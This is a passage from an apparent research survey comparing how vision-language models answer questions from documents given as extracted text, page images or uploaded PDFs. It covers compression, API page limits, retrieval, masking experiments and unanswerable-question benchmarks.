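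After training, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on images rose from 30.71% to 92.72%, while its accuracy on text stayed about the same, at 94.09%. Its average reply to an image grew from 4 words to 110. Since the encoder didn't change, the model must already have been getting what it needed from the images. Asking the untrained model to work step by step had already raised its accuracy on images by 56 of the 62 points, so the training mostly taught it to show its work when the problem came as an image.

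Results on other benchmarks are less clear. After the same training, InternVL3-8B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 34% to 68% with images, but it also rose from 60% to 75% with text, probably because the model now reasoned before answering in both formats. When Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on MMLU instead, the gap between its text and image scores on that test shrank from 7.4 points to 0.5, mainly because its text score fell by six points. Each result comes from a single training run.

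Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, developed a similar remedy. They printed text problems as images, kept those that a model solved from text but not from the image, and trained the model on them. They report gains on benchmarks of real charts and diagrams as well, although the training images contained only printed text.

They also measured how often misreading caused the errors. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 144 of 500 printed mathematics problems wrongly, but had transcribed 133 of those (92%) correctly. This is only weak evidence that misreading was rarely the cause, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly and got about a quarter wrong even from the original text. Its scores are better evidence, since it got 76.4% from its own transcripts, 75.5% from the original text and 70.9% from the image.

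### Text that a model reads but doesn't use

Mathematics problems are short and every word in them matters, but a question about a passage may concern only one fact. In that case, something other than missing calculation may lower the score on images. Shi printed only the passages that contained the evidence and counted a question as recognized if the answer appeared in the model's transcript. With letters 15 pixels high, Qwen3-VL-8B recognized 84% of the answers. On those questions it scored 66.4% from its transcript and 55.7% from the image. Larger Qwen models recognized more, but the gap between the two scores stayed between 11 and 14 points from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) likewise found that a larger model isn't necessarily better at handling printed text.

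Models that reasoned at length before answering had smaller gaps, and in nearly 90% of cases their reasoning repeated part of the passage. When Shi forced two of these models to skip the reasoning, the gap grew from −1.5 to 11.2 points in one and from 6.0 to 13.1 in the other. Cutting the reasoning down to quoted evidence kept most of the benefit if the evidence still contained the answer, and none if the answer was removed. Shi therefore attributes the gain to having the answer in words, while Sun and colleagues attribute it to working through the problem. Both could be right, since the answer is stated in a passage but not in a mathematics problem.

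### What a loss on page images means

Given these results, models that did worse with page images than with text in the earlier experiments may have read the page badly, or read it and answered too quickly. Their low scores don't show that they ignored the page or that the page lacked the answer. A prompt or a few hours of training can remove much of the loss, so it isn't a permanent limit.

The same effect can go unnoticed in experiments where images score higher than text. In an invented example, a model scores 60% from extracted text, 52% from the same text printed as an image and 66% from the real page. The page's six-point lead over extracted text combines a 14-point gain from layout and figures with an eight-point loss from reading words as pixels. Pottanigari and colleagues, for instance, ran the first and third conditions but not the second, so their lead for images may understate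 what the visual evidence contributes.

A printout may be easier to read than a real page, so results from the middle condition need careful interpretation. Sun and colleagues took 100 questions about Wikipedia passages and gave models either the passage, a printout of it or a screenshot of the matching web page. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 95.0% with the text, 95.5% with the printout and 84.5% with the screenshot. But the screenshots didn't always have the same wording as the passages, so the lower screenshot score may come from the changed content.

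When questions about scientific papers didn't depend on figures or tables, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% from text, 70.9% from an image of the same text printed plainly, and 77.3% from the original PDF pages. Sun and colleagues suggest that models do well on real pages because they trained on many PDFs. That can't explain the 19-point gap between the text and its plain image, so something about the text condition probably lowered the score.

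### Printing text to save tokens

Other researchers print text as images because a picture of a page can take fewer tokens than its words. If they can do this without losing accuracy, reading from pixels must hurt accuracy less than the results above suggest.

In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) trained a model to transcribe pages from very few image tokens. It recovered about 97% of the text when the image used up to ten times fewer tokens than the words, and about 60% at twenty times fewer, although the second figure comes from only four pages. Wei and colleagues say that transcription alone doesn't fully validate compressing text as images. Their caution fits Shi's results, in which compressing long documents fivefold cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on questions about them from 58.5% to 27.7%.

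Milder compression can work without any training. Li, Lan and Zhou (2025), in *Text or Pixels?*, hid a number in a passage of up to about 2,400 tokens and asked models to find it. Given the passage as an image, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B found the number 97–99% of the time, compared with 100% from text, and used 38–58% fewer tokens. Accuracy fell sharply when they packed in more text. Finding one number among irrelevant sentences is also easy, so these results are weak evidence about questions that draw on the whole passage.

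*Glyph* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) trained a model specifically to read rendered text. It averaged 50.6% on LongBench, compared with 47.5% for Qwen3-8B and 49.3% for GLM-4-9B, which read the text itself. It also used three to four times fewer input tokens. The models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the image.

In *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, Ge (2026) ran the same-model comparison on Glyph and four general models from 2026, using 2,086 multiple-choice questions from QuALITY on articles of roughly 5,900 tokens.

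| | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, image | Input tokens, text ÷ image | Output tokens, image ÷ text | Cost of images (text = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 92.7% | 88.2% | 1.36 | 2.14 | 1.26 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 91.7% | 87.0% | 1.13 | 1.53 | 1.17 |
| Kimi-K3 | 94.7% | 92.5% | 1.78 | 2.07 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.9% | 91.2% | 1.97 | 2.47 | 0.90 |
| Glyph | 79.3% | 68.1% | 1.79 | 1.13 | 0.79 |

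The general models lost between two and five points, while Glyph lost eleven. The general models' losses might be slightly larger on new material, because Ge chose font sizes for them by their accuracy on these same questions. Lau and colleagues found similar losses in Gemma4-31B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.6-Flash, averaging 2.5 points on printed mathematics problems and 7.5 on graduate-level science questions.

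All the models in Ge's test wrote more from images than from text, the opposite of what Sun and colleagues saw. Ge suggests that a model trained to reason at length responds to the difficulty of reading pixels by reasoning more, while a model without that training gives a quick and worse answer. The extra reasoning can be explained without assuming that the model lost content when reading the images, because when Kimi-K3 answered from its own transcripts, its accuracy returned to the text level (94.7%) and so did its output length.

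The longer output matters for cost, because providers charge more for output than for input. Let *P* be the input tokens of the text, *d* the output tokens the model writes from text, *c* the compression of the input, *r* the growth in output and *w* the price of an output token relative to an input token. When *r* is above 1, images are cheaper if

*d* < (1 − 1/*c*) × *P* ÷ (*w* × (*r* − 1))

For Kimi-K3, with *P* = 5,900, *c* = 1.78, *r* = 2.11 and *w* = 5, the limit is about 465 tokens. Its answers from text averaged 302 tokens, so images saved money. Qwen3.8-27B's limit was about 117 tokens and its answers from text averaged 702, so images cost more.

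The models differ more on longer inputs than on QuALITY. Ge also tested two of them on 100 questions at each length from RULER, a long-context benchmark. At 8,000 tokens, Kimi-K3 scored 97.7% from text and 92.7% from images. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 96.0% from text and 77.7% from images, and nearly all the extra failures were wrong answers, not replies that ran out of space. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 2.6 points lower from images at 128,000 tokens, and at most 5.0 points lower at any length.

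## Long PDFs: page limits, failed requests and retrieved pages

With a long PDF, an input can score badly because part of it never reached the model. Pottanigari and colleagues left documents of more than 50 pages out of their main results for this reason. Ak and colleagues at Amazon kept them in. They sent whole documents from MMLongBench-Doc and LongDocURL to Claude Sonnet 4.5 through a hosted API, and to three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 on local servers. In the table, "uploaded PDF" means the unmodified file, and the text comes from the MinerU parser. Failed requests scored zero, and the last column leaves them out.

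| Accuracy (%) | MMLongBench-Doc | LongDocURL | Failed requests on LongDocURL (of 2,325) | LongDocURL, completed requests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, uploaded PDF | 52.2 | 41.4 | 736 | 61 |
| Sonnet 4.5, page images | 47.7 | 36.0 | 38 at most | 36–37 |
| Sonnet 4.5, text | 48.0 | 58.2 | 38 at most | 58–59 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, page images | 55.9 | 59.2 | 38 at most | 59–60 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, text | 39.0 | 35.9 | 895 | 58 |

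On MMLongBench-Doc, Sonnet scored about the same with images as with text, while Qwen3.5-9B scored 17 points higher with images. On LongDocURL, Sonnet scored 22 points higher with text, while Qwen scored 23 points higher with images.

Sonnet's overall scores from text and images tied on MMLongBench-Doc, but it did better from text on table questions (61.6% against 51.5%) and better from images on chart questions (48.6% against 25.3%).

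### How much of the gap is delivery

Nearly all of Qwen's gap between text and images on LongDocURL comes from failed requests. The text runs failed on 18% of the questions about the shortest documents and 72% of those about the longest, probably because the text exceeded a limit on input length. When the text requests succeeded, Qwen scored about 58%, within a point or two of its score from images. On MMLongBench-Doc, none of the 9-billion-parameter model's text requests failed, so the 17-point lead for images there reflects how well the model could use each input.

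Sonnet's image requests rarely failed, but the API accepted at most 100 images at a time. For longer documents, Ak and colleagues merged several pages into each image. Each page used about 914 tokens in documents of 50–100 pages but about 60 in documents of 100–150 pages, so most of the detail was lost. Sonnet scored 20.4% from images on documents of 100 pages or more and 44.4% on shorter ones.

Merging can't explain the whole gap, because text also scored about 59% on the shorter documents, where no pages were merged, and was still about 15 points ahead.

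| Images minus text (points) | MMLongBench-Doc | LongDocURL, as published | LongDocURL, without the delivery problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | −0.3 | −22.2 | about −15 (documents under 100 pages) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +16.9 | +23.3 | about +1 (completed text requests) |

The corrected figures are rough but much more consistent than the published ones. For both models, the gap between image and text scores is about 15 points more favorable to text on LongDocURL than on the other benchmark, which fits the fact that LongDocURL's questions came from parser output. On both benchmarks, the gap is about 16 points more favorable to images with Qwen than with Sonnet.

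Ak and colleagues tested whether the merging caused the loss by splitting each long document into chunks of at most 100 pages. Sonnet answered from each chunk and then combined its answers. It scored 19.3%, no better than before, and they conclude that most of the loss is intrinsic to sending whole documents as images. Their Qwen results contradict this. Qwen3.5-9B received every page separately, and its accuracy from images fell only from 59.8% on documents of 50–75 pages to 55.9% on those of 125–150. The problem therefore seems to be Sonnet or the way its API handles many images. Chunking can also introduce errors, since a chunk without the evidence can produce a wrong answer that Sonnet keeps when it combines the answers.

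Sonnet scored 64.3% on LongDocURL when Ak and colleagues sent only the five pages ranked highest by ColQwen2.5, a model that searches page images. This was 28 points above its score from all the page images and 6 above its score from the full text, and it used about 7,500 input tokens instead of 44,000. The five page images were also larger, because the whole-document runs had capped each page at 1,024 pixels on its longest side. But the same cap lowered Sonnet's score by only 2.4 points in a five-page test on MMLongBench-Doc, so it probably explains little of the difference. Sonnet can evidently read LongDocURL's pages but does badly when it has to find the right one among dozens.

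The models behind all of these scores answered without reasoning. Ak and colleagues report that reasoning adds up to about six points and never changes the ranking of the inputs, but they tested it only with page images, not text. The experiments with printed problems showed that skipping reasoning can lower scores far more with images than with text, so reasoning could still change which of the two ranks higher.

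### What a provider does with an uploaded PDF

The uploaded PDF was Sonnet's best whole-document input on MMLongBench-Doc, scoring 4.5 points above page images (95% confidence interval, 1.7 to 7.3). It is combined input (page images plus extracted text), as Anthropic's *PDF support* page confirms. Its lead over images can't be attributed to the text alone, because the 1,024-pixel cap didn't apply to pages in the PDF runs.

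Sending each page as both an image and extracted text uses up the context window, the maximum input a model accepts. Ak and colleagues measured about 2,050 tokens per page on PDFs of 50–100 pages, so their 200,000-token window holds about 98 pages. A dense document can exceed the limit well before that. Their failure rate rose from 8% on documents of 50–75 pages to 68% on those of 125–150.

| LongDocURL accuracy by document length (%) | 50–75 pages | 75–100 | 100–125 | 125–150 |
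|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, uploaded PDF | 57.4 | 45.9 | 22.6 | 14.8 |
| Sonnet 4.5, text | 59.3 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 55.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5, five retrieved page images | 64.3 | 65.3 | 64.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, all page images | 59.8 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 55.9 |

Among the requests that succeeded, accuracy with the uploaded PDF fell much less, from 62.4% to 46.7%. Most of the drop in the top row came from API errors.

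These limits have since changed, and Anthropic now accepts 600 pages per request, or 100 if the context window is under a million tokens. At the rate above, a million tokens holds roughly 490 pages, so a dense PDF can fail before it reaches the 600-page limit. The limit also depends on the platform. AWS's *API restrictions* page lists a maximum of 100 pages for Claude on Amazon's own service.

An uploaded PDF can also lose its images without any error message. According to a May 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation, the Converse API in Amazon Bedrock gives Claude only the extracted text unless the developer turns on citations, a feature that makes the model cite passages from the document. A three-page PDF takes about 1,000 tokens in text-only mode and about 7,000 with images. Ak and colleagues turned citations on, though they describe the text-only fallback as a property of the Claude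 API in general. A developer who left citations off would be running a text-only experiment without knowing it, and the token count would be the only obvious sign.

OpenAI handles PDFs much as Anthropic does, and states that its models receive both the extracted text and the page images. Developers can set visual detail to low or high, so two runs labeled "PDF input" can use different image resolutions. OpenAI warns in its *File inputs* guide that the API doesn't extract embedded images or charts from files other than PDFs, and advises converting them to PDF first. A report uploaded as a Word file would therefore lose its charts.

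According to Google's *Document understanding* guide, Gemini reads PDFs of up to 1,000 pages with "native vision" and other document types as plain text. Gemini 3 models can also receive the text stored in the PDF, so their PDF input isn't purely visual.

Software between the developer and the model can change the input again. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, offers an OCR option for PDFs that keeps all the extracted text but passes on at most eight images per request. Testing a 40-page report full of charts this way would test mostly text. In the Claude app, files stored in a project go through text extraction only, except for multimodal PDFs, according to Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude?*

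In an ablation, it is safest for researchers to render the pages and extract the text themselves, then send each explicitly. Otherwise, when they compare "PDF" with "text" through an API, the PDF input includes images at a resolution the provider chose.

### When the format also changes which pages are found

Most systems for long documents, like SimpleDoc, retrieve a few relevant pages and send only those to the model. If the search runs on text in one condition and on page images in the other, the model gets different pages as well as a different format.

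Suppose the search finds an evidence page for a share *h* of the questions. The model answers a share *f* of those correctly, and a share *m* of the questions for which the search missed. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = *h* × *f* + (1 − *h*) × *m*

A difference in format should show up in *f*, while a difference in search changes *h*. Ak and colleagues varied the search but always sent Sonnet the five chosen pages as images, so we can see from their data how much *h* matters. BM25, a long-established method, ranks pages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. BGE-M3 compares meanings instead of words, and here a second model, Cohere's reranker, reorders its results. Nemotron-ColEmbed, like ColQwen2.5, searches page images.

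| Search method | MMLongBench-Doc: evidence found | MMLongBench-Doc: accuracy | LongDocURL: evidence found | LongDocURL: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 on text | 65.6% | 40.7% | 74.0% | 55.5% |
| BGE-M3 on text, reranked | 77.5% | 47.2% | 86.6% | 62.3% |
| ColQwen2.5 on images | 84.2% | 50.8% | 90.1% | 64.3% |
| Nemotron-ColEmbed on images | 88.9% | 50.8% | 93.8% | 64.4% |

("Evidence found" is the share of answerable questions for which at least one gold page was among the five.)

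On LongDocURL, switching from BM25 to ColQwen2.5 raised *h* by 16.1 points and accuracy by 8.8. If *f* and *m* were the same for both, the equation gives an *f* of about 70% and an *m* of about 15%. With those values, the predicted accuracy is 62.4% for the reranked text search, almost exactly what Sonnet scored, and 66.3% for Nemotron-ColEmbed, which is two points too high. If an experiment had paired BM25 with text input and ColQwen2.5 with image input, about nine points of the gain attributed to images would have come from the search.

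### Text search against image search in UniDoc-Bench

*UniDoc-Bench* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) paired search and input format in this way. The Salesforce team collected 70,000 PDF pages from eight fields, such as finance and law. GPT-4.1 drafted 1,600 questions from parsed passages, tables and figures, and people checked and rewrote them. Each system searched the whole collection for a field and gave its ten best results to GPT-4.1. To measure completeness, a model then broke each reference answer into facts and checked how many appeared in the response.

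| Completeness (%) | In the introduction | In the results table |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images, searched separately | 68.4 | 65.4 |
| Text search | 65.3 | 61.9 |
| One search model for both text and images | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Image search | 54.5 | 52.7 |

The paper gives two sets of figures without explaining why they differ. Separate searches rank first and image search ranks last in both, but the order of text search and the single multimodal search differs between the sets, so the sources don't establish which of those two performs better.

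The label "text search" is misleading because the system also gave GPT-4.1 the images and tables linked to the text passages it found. On questions that need an image, this system scored 61.6%, compared with 48.6% for image search. Text search probably did better there because it gave the model a cropped figure, while image search gave it ten full pages.

Image search found slightly more of the pages with evidence than text search did (82.1% recall against 79.0%), but more of what it retrieved was irrelevant (16.6% precision against 27.3%). To explain image search's weaker results, Peng and colleagues suggest that the extra pages distracted GPT-4.1 and that the model handles passages with separate figures better than whole pages.

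One comparison in the study gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the correct evidence without a search. The model scored 84.0% from parsed passages, tables and figures and 76.3% from images of the pages that contained them. Parsed passages had an advantage because the questions had been written from them. When the model had to rely on separate text and image searches, it scored 77.0%, so imperfect search lowered its score about as much as receiving page images did.

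### Weak search or weak text

Text search can fail because of a poor search method or poor text. Asenov, Goldwater and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Retrieval or Representation?*, using VisR-Bench, a set of questions about long documents in many languages, where each question has one evidence page. They kept BM25 fixed and changed the text it searched, using several OCR systems and different ways of splitting or simplifying words.

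Better text raised the share of questions for which the evidence page ranked in the top five by an average of 8.9 percentage points across 15 languages. On pages dominated by figures, the gain reached 31.1 points when a small vision-language model described the figures. Without such descriptions, a text search has little to match. Asenov and colleagues conclude that much of the reported advantage of image search reflects poor transcription.

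Their evidence is strong for figures, but the gain doesn't show that text works better than vision, since a model had to look at the page to write the description. They also chose the best settings for each language using the same score they report, so the multilingual gains are somewhat optimistic. They measured only whether the page was found, not whether a model then answered correctly.

Khalighinejad, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Document-as-Image Representations Fall Short for Scientific Retrieval*, using a cleaner collection of 8,210 scientific papers with their LaTeX source files. For each of 547 questions, the task was to find the one paper that answers it. They scored each method from 0 to 1 with nDCG@10, which is higher when the right paper is nearer the top of the first ten results.

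The best text method averaged 0.74 (0.75 with added figure descriptions), and the best page-image method averaged 0.71. Replacing the LaTeX source with text extracted from the PDF lowered the text score by at most 0.02, so poor extraction isn't a problem for these papers. Text search probably worked on figure questions because captions and nearby paragraphs describe the figures.

The claim that page images are "consistently suboptimal" is too strong. ColQwen2.5 scored slightly higher on average with page images (0.71) than with plain text (0.70), and on the 100 figure questions it scored 0.86 with images and 0.80 with text. Page images also generally beat text on ViDoRe, whose slides and business reports have fewer words per page. Khalighinejad and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies to text-rich scientific documents.

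Neither study fully explains why Ak and colleagues' best image search found evidence for about nine percentage points more questions than their best text search. They searched text without figure descriptions, which would handicap text search on charts and photographs. But better descriptions couldn't close the whole gap, because image search also led by 5.6 points on MMLongBench-Doc and 4.0 on LongDocURL when they counted only questions whose evidence contained no figure, chart or table.

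### Agents that choose their own pages

An agent can choose which pages to read while it answers. Ak and colleagues built one that can search the text, open pages as images, or request a single figure or table. With Sonnet, it scored 62.5% on MMLongBench-Doc and 65.9% on LongDocURL, the highest of their own systems on both. It requested a separate table on 51% of table questions and 8% of chart questions, and a separate figure on 34% of chart questions. These requests show what the model looked for, but not which input its answer depended on.

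They also tried choosing a system for each question, as Pottanigari and colleagues' router did. Even when they used the annotators' own evidence types and picked the best of four systems for each type, the score rose by only 0.2 points on MMLongBench-Doc and 0.6 on LongDocURL, because the agent was already best on almost every type. Counting a question as correct if any of the four systems answered it correctly would add 12.5 and 13.5 points, but part of that gain is luck, because four attempts have more chances to be right than one.

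Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DocAtlas*, ran an ablation inside such an agent. Their system first divides a document into a tree of sections with summaries. The agent searches the tree, reads pages, writes notes and reviews them. For each page it reads, it gets an image of the whole page, the text in Markdown and cropped pictures of the figures. GPT-5.4 scored 71.4% on MMLongBench-Doc with the agent and 62.4% without it.

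| DocAtlas accuracy (%) | Full system | Without page images | Without cropped figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running text | 68.8 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| Layout | 69.0 | 62.3 | 70.0 |
| Chart | 68.2 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| Table | 74.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 |
| Figure | 69.8 | 58.8 | 63.3 |
| All questions | 71.4 | 65.7 | 67.2 |

Removing the page images lowered the score by 5.7 points overall and 11.0 on figures, the largest loss from removing any one component. Ak and colleagues treat differences under about three points on this benchmark as noise, so the overall loss is probably real. The agent still had the cropped figures, so this isn't a text-only result. Removing both kinds of picture could lower the score much more than removing either one alone, since a chart appears in both the page image and a crop. DocAtlas doesn't include a run with both removed.

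Removing the images also affects the search. The agent writes what it finds into the section tree, and later searches use those notes. An agent that can't see a chart on page 12 may write a poorer note, search elsewhere and read different pages. The 5.7 points therefore include both the effect of losing images on the pages GPT-5.4 read and the effect of missing relevant pages. Giving it the pages the full system chose, without their images, would separate the two effects.

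## Masking, swapping or contradicting the evidence

Removing a whole input tests whether a model needs it, but not how much the model relies on it when both the text and the image are present. To measure reliance, researchers keep both and change a small part of one, by hiding the region that holds the answer, replacing it, or making the text and the image disagree.

### Hiding or swapping an object in a photograph

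*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs, but its methods carry over to documents. Its main test, POPE, consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object, such as a baseball glove, is in a picture.

One study of seven models first deleted image tokens at random before the language model received them. Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about three points when 75% of the tokens were removed. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B scored slightly higher with a quarter of the tokens removed than with all of them present. The seven models do need the image, since without it they scored 50–57%, which is about chance.

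One reason for the small loss, Lan and colleagues point out, is that the vision encoder mixes information between patches, so a remaining token may carry some of what its deleted neighbours showed. The questions are also coarse. A baseball glove covers many patches, while a number in a financial table may cover one or two, so documents probably tolerate much less deletion. This is consistent with Jo and colleagues' tests on scientific papers, where accuracy rose by 15 points with more image tokens.

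Random deletion doesn't target the evidence, so the next experiment did. It used only questions whose correct answer was yes.

1. GPT-5 picks out the object named in the question.
2. Detection software finds the object in the photograph and traces its outline.
3. The researchers make three altered pictures. In one they black out the object's pixels, in another they black out the whole rectangle around it, and in the last they have Gemini 3 replace it with an unrelated object.
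4. The model answers the original question about each picture.

| Share of "yes" answers on POPE | Original | Object blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

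Answering "yes" after the object has been blacked out isn't clearly a mistake. A glove-shaped black patch on a baseball player's hand is good evidence of a glove, and many people would probably answer yes. Covering the whole rectangle around the object also hides its outline, and the share of yes answers then falls much further. The swapped pictures are a better test because the correct answer is no, and the models still said yes in 27–63% of cases. Some of those answers could be reasonable, for example if the photograph contains a second object of the same kind.

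Lan and colleagues conclude that these models rely on images only shallowly. Their results support a weaker claim, since swapping the object changed most answers for four of the six models. The results also depend on the benchmark. On MME, another set of questions about pictures, blacking out the rectangle cut the share of yes answers from 74–85% to 20–45%.

A black patch may also lower accuracy even if it hides nothing relevant, because few of the photographs and pages used in training contain black rectangles and unfamiliar input can disturb an answer. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) describes a control for this on pictures of the retina, where each question asks about signs of disease in a named region. The model answers once with that region masked and once with a random region of the same area masked. The answer depends on what was in the named region if masking it has the larger effect,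 while similar effects mean the model is reacting to masking in general. A control like this would make POPE results easier to interpret.

### A margin that moves before the answer

A model can become much less sure of an answer without changing it. To detect this, Lan and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible answers:

Δ = log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no)

The model prefers yes when Δ is above zero and no when it is below. If Δ is 4 for the original picture, yes gets about 98% of the probability shared between the two answers. If blacking out the object lowers Δ to 1, yes still gets 73%, so the answer and the accuracy stay the same even though the model has lost most of its preference. If Δ then falls to −0.5, yes gets 38% and the answer changes to no.

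In the real data, Δ was highest for the original pictures, fell with every change to the object, and was close to zero with no image. Δ for the altered pictures stayed above the no-image level, so the rest of the scene was still shifting the models towards yes. Much of this change does not show up in a benchmark that counts only answers.

The researchers also gave the models a third option, "unknown", to see whether they would use it when the evidence was poor. Gemma-3-12B chose it for 78% of pictures that were three-quarters noise, and Qwen3-VL-32B for 81%. But neither model chose it when there was no picture, a result similar to the mirage effect, and most of the other models hardly ever chose it. The yes-or-no format is therefore not the only reason models keep giving definite answers.

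### Hiding a fact that a document repeats

Masking is harder in documents because they often repeat facts. Annotators usually mark only one place where a fact appears, so a model that still answers correctly after a researcher masks that place may have read the fact elsewhere.

*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) describes a way to find and mask the copies.

1. A vision-language model looks at the marked region and writes down the fact it contains, along with the key words or numbers as printed.
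2. Software collects other blocks of text from pages that contain one of those strings or that match the fact in a keyword search.
3. The same model checks whether each block, by itself, establishes the same fact with the same value.
4. The researchers mask the marked region and every copy that passes the check.

Masking the copies too reduced the share of answers that survived from 76–86% to 32–38% for the three models tested. Many answers therefore depended on evidence that the models could find elsewhere, and masking only the marked region would have wrongly suggested that most answers didn't depend on it. Even the lower figure probably overstates how often models do without the evidence, because the search for copies found only about half of the pages that contained one, short of the researchers' 70% goal. Some of the surviving answers may also have come from memory, guesses or calculations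 from other numbers.

The reverse test hides everything except the evidence. *Spatially Grounded Explanations in Vision Language Models for Document Visual Question Answering* (2025) has a model point to the regions of a DocVQA page that support its answer, then blacks out the rest of the page and asks the question again. If the answer stays the same, the cited regions are sufficient. This doesn't show that the model used them the first time, because it might have read the answer from a copy elsewhere on the page.

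Both tests have a problem with documents that they don't have with photographs. A table cell covered in the colour of the paper looks natural, but the model may take it for a real blank and reply that the company reported nothing for that year. A black box avoids this misreading but looks like a redaction. Either way, the model may decline to answer for reasons that have little to do with where it would normally look for the answer.

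### Evidence that the model can't already know

Replacing the evidence avoids the ambiguity of a blank, because the altered picture has its own correct answer. It also shows whether a model is answering from memory. *CounterCount* (2026) tests 16 models on synthetic pictures in which a familiar subject has an unusual number of some feature. Accuracy was 91.6% on ordinary versions and 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored close to perfect on both. Most of the wrong answers gave the usual number. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) also uses edited pictures. GPT-5 got 85.1% right in the industrial category but only 15.1% in counting, where 84.5% of its answers matched what prior knowledge would suggest. A model's reliance on the picture can vary greatly between kinds of question.

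In *SciDocBench*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built software that makes a similar edit to scientific papers, replacing a figure with one that shows different values.

1. It splits a paper's pages into blocks and records the position of each figure, table and caption.
2. It draws a new chart or table from chosen values.
3. It places the new item exactly where the old one was and, if necessary, rewrites the caption or a nearby sentence to match.
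4. The correct answer comes from the values used to draw the item.

The rest of the paper stays real, and a model can't have seen the new values in training. Wu and colleagues used these pages to train models, not to test them. Their training set has 3,924 examples for supervised learning and 10,143 for reinforcement learning, and only some contain an inserted item. Asking the same question about the original and altered pages would show how often an answer follows the change, but they didn't do this.

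Training on this set raised Qwen3.6-27B's score on their benchmark from 40.0 to 45.3, and reinforcement learning took it to 45.7. The model gained because it finished more often, so the higher score isn't good evidence that it read the papers better. Before training, it gave a final answer in only 323 of 496 cases, and the other 173 scored zero. After supervised training, it gave one in 461. The average score per final answer fell from about 61 to about 49, though the extra answers may have been to harder questions.

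The benchmark has 124 questions that experts wrote about real papers. Each question comes in English and Chinese, and models get the papers either as page images or as extracted text interleaved with the figures, for 496 cases in total. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 62.6. Across 13 models, scores averaged 2.0 points higher with page images than with interleaved text, but Kimi-K2.5 did 9.0 points better with images and GPT-5.6 Luna did 7.0 points better with interleaved text. Both versions include the figures, so the gap reflects how the papers are presented rather than the value of seeing a figure. On a question that asks the model to audit a table with planted errors, Claude Opus 5 found two of the errors but missed an incorrect mean.

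### Changing the question and leaving the page alone

Researchers can avoid odd-looking pages by editing the question instead. *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents* (2025) introduces VRD-UQA, a method that turns answerable questions into plausible ones with no answer in the document. It starts with 300 questions each from DUDE and MPDocVQA, two sets of questions about multi-page documents.

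1. Software finds names, dates, numbers and similar items in the question and throughout the document.
2. It replaces one to three items in the question with others of the same type from the same document. A question about 2009 might become one about 2011, or "figure" might become "table".
3. A language model smooths the wording but has to keep the replacements.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash checks each page and keeps the question only if no page answers it.

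Of 2,176 altered questions, 593 passed. Human reviewers agreed with Gemini on about 97% of the questions it had marked unanswerable. The twelve models then went through each document page by page, and the only correct reply was that there was no answer. The page score is the average share of pages on which the model gave this reply. The document score counts a question only if the model gave it on every page.

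| Correctly declined | DUDE, pages | DUDE, whole documents | MPDocVQA, pages | MPDocVQA, whole documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 24.8% | 7.0% | 21.1% | 3.7% |
| Molmo 7B | 55.4% | 23.0% | 78.0% | 34.0% |
| Ovis1.6 9B | 67.4% | 24.1% | 79.2% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 68.0% | 28.9% | 79.6% | 32.5% |
| o3 | 66.3% | 23.9% | 73.8% | 16.3% |

The best of the twelve models handled 59.9% of whole documents correctly on DUDE and 58.1% on MPDocVQA. These scores look low partly because an error on any page counts as failure for the whole document. If its errors were independent, a model that declines correctly on 80% of pages would get every page of a seven-page document right only 21% of the time.

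Models failed most often when the replacement item appeared on the page they were given. If the question mentions 2011 and 2011 appears in another table on the page, a model that matches words will find something to answer with. Models handled changed places and numbers better than changed references to document structure, such as "figure" in place of "table". These patterns suggest that the models often match part of a question to a page without checking the rest.

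VRD-UQA's scores can't show how careful a model is overall, because a model that declined every question would score 100%. Adding OCR text and warning the model that a question might have no answer each improved the scores, and doing both worked best. But Xu and colleagues found that a similar instruction also made their model decline more than a quarter of the answerable questions. VRD-UQA would need to include the original questions in its scores to show whether a model reads documents better or just declines more often.

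### Text that contradicts the page

Extracted text sometimes contradicts the displayed page in ordinary files. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a Word document with the sentence "the contract is valid" and a floating text box that places the word "not" between "is" and "valid". A person reading the page sees that the contract is not valid. Two common extraction tools, markitdown and python-docx, leave out the box, and Docling puts the word "not" after the paragraph. A model that receives both the extracted text and an image of the page then gets two opposite answers.

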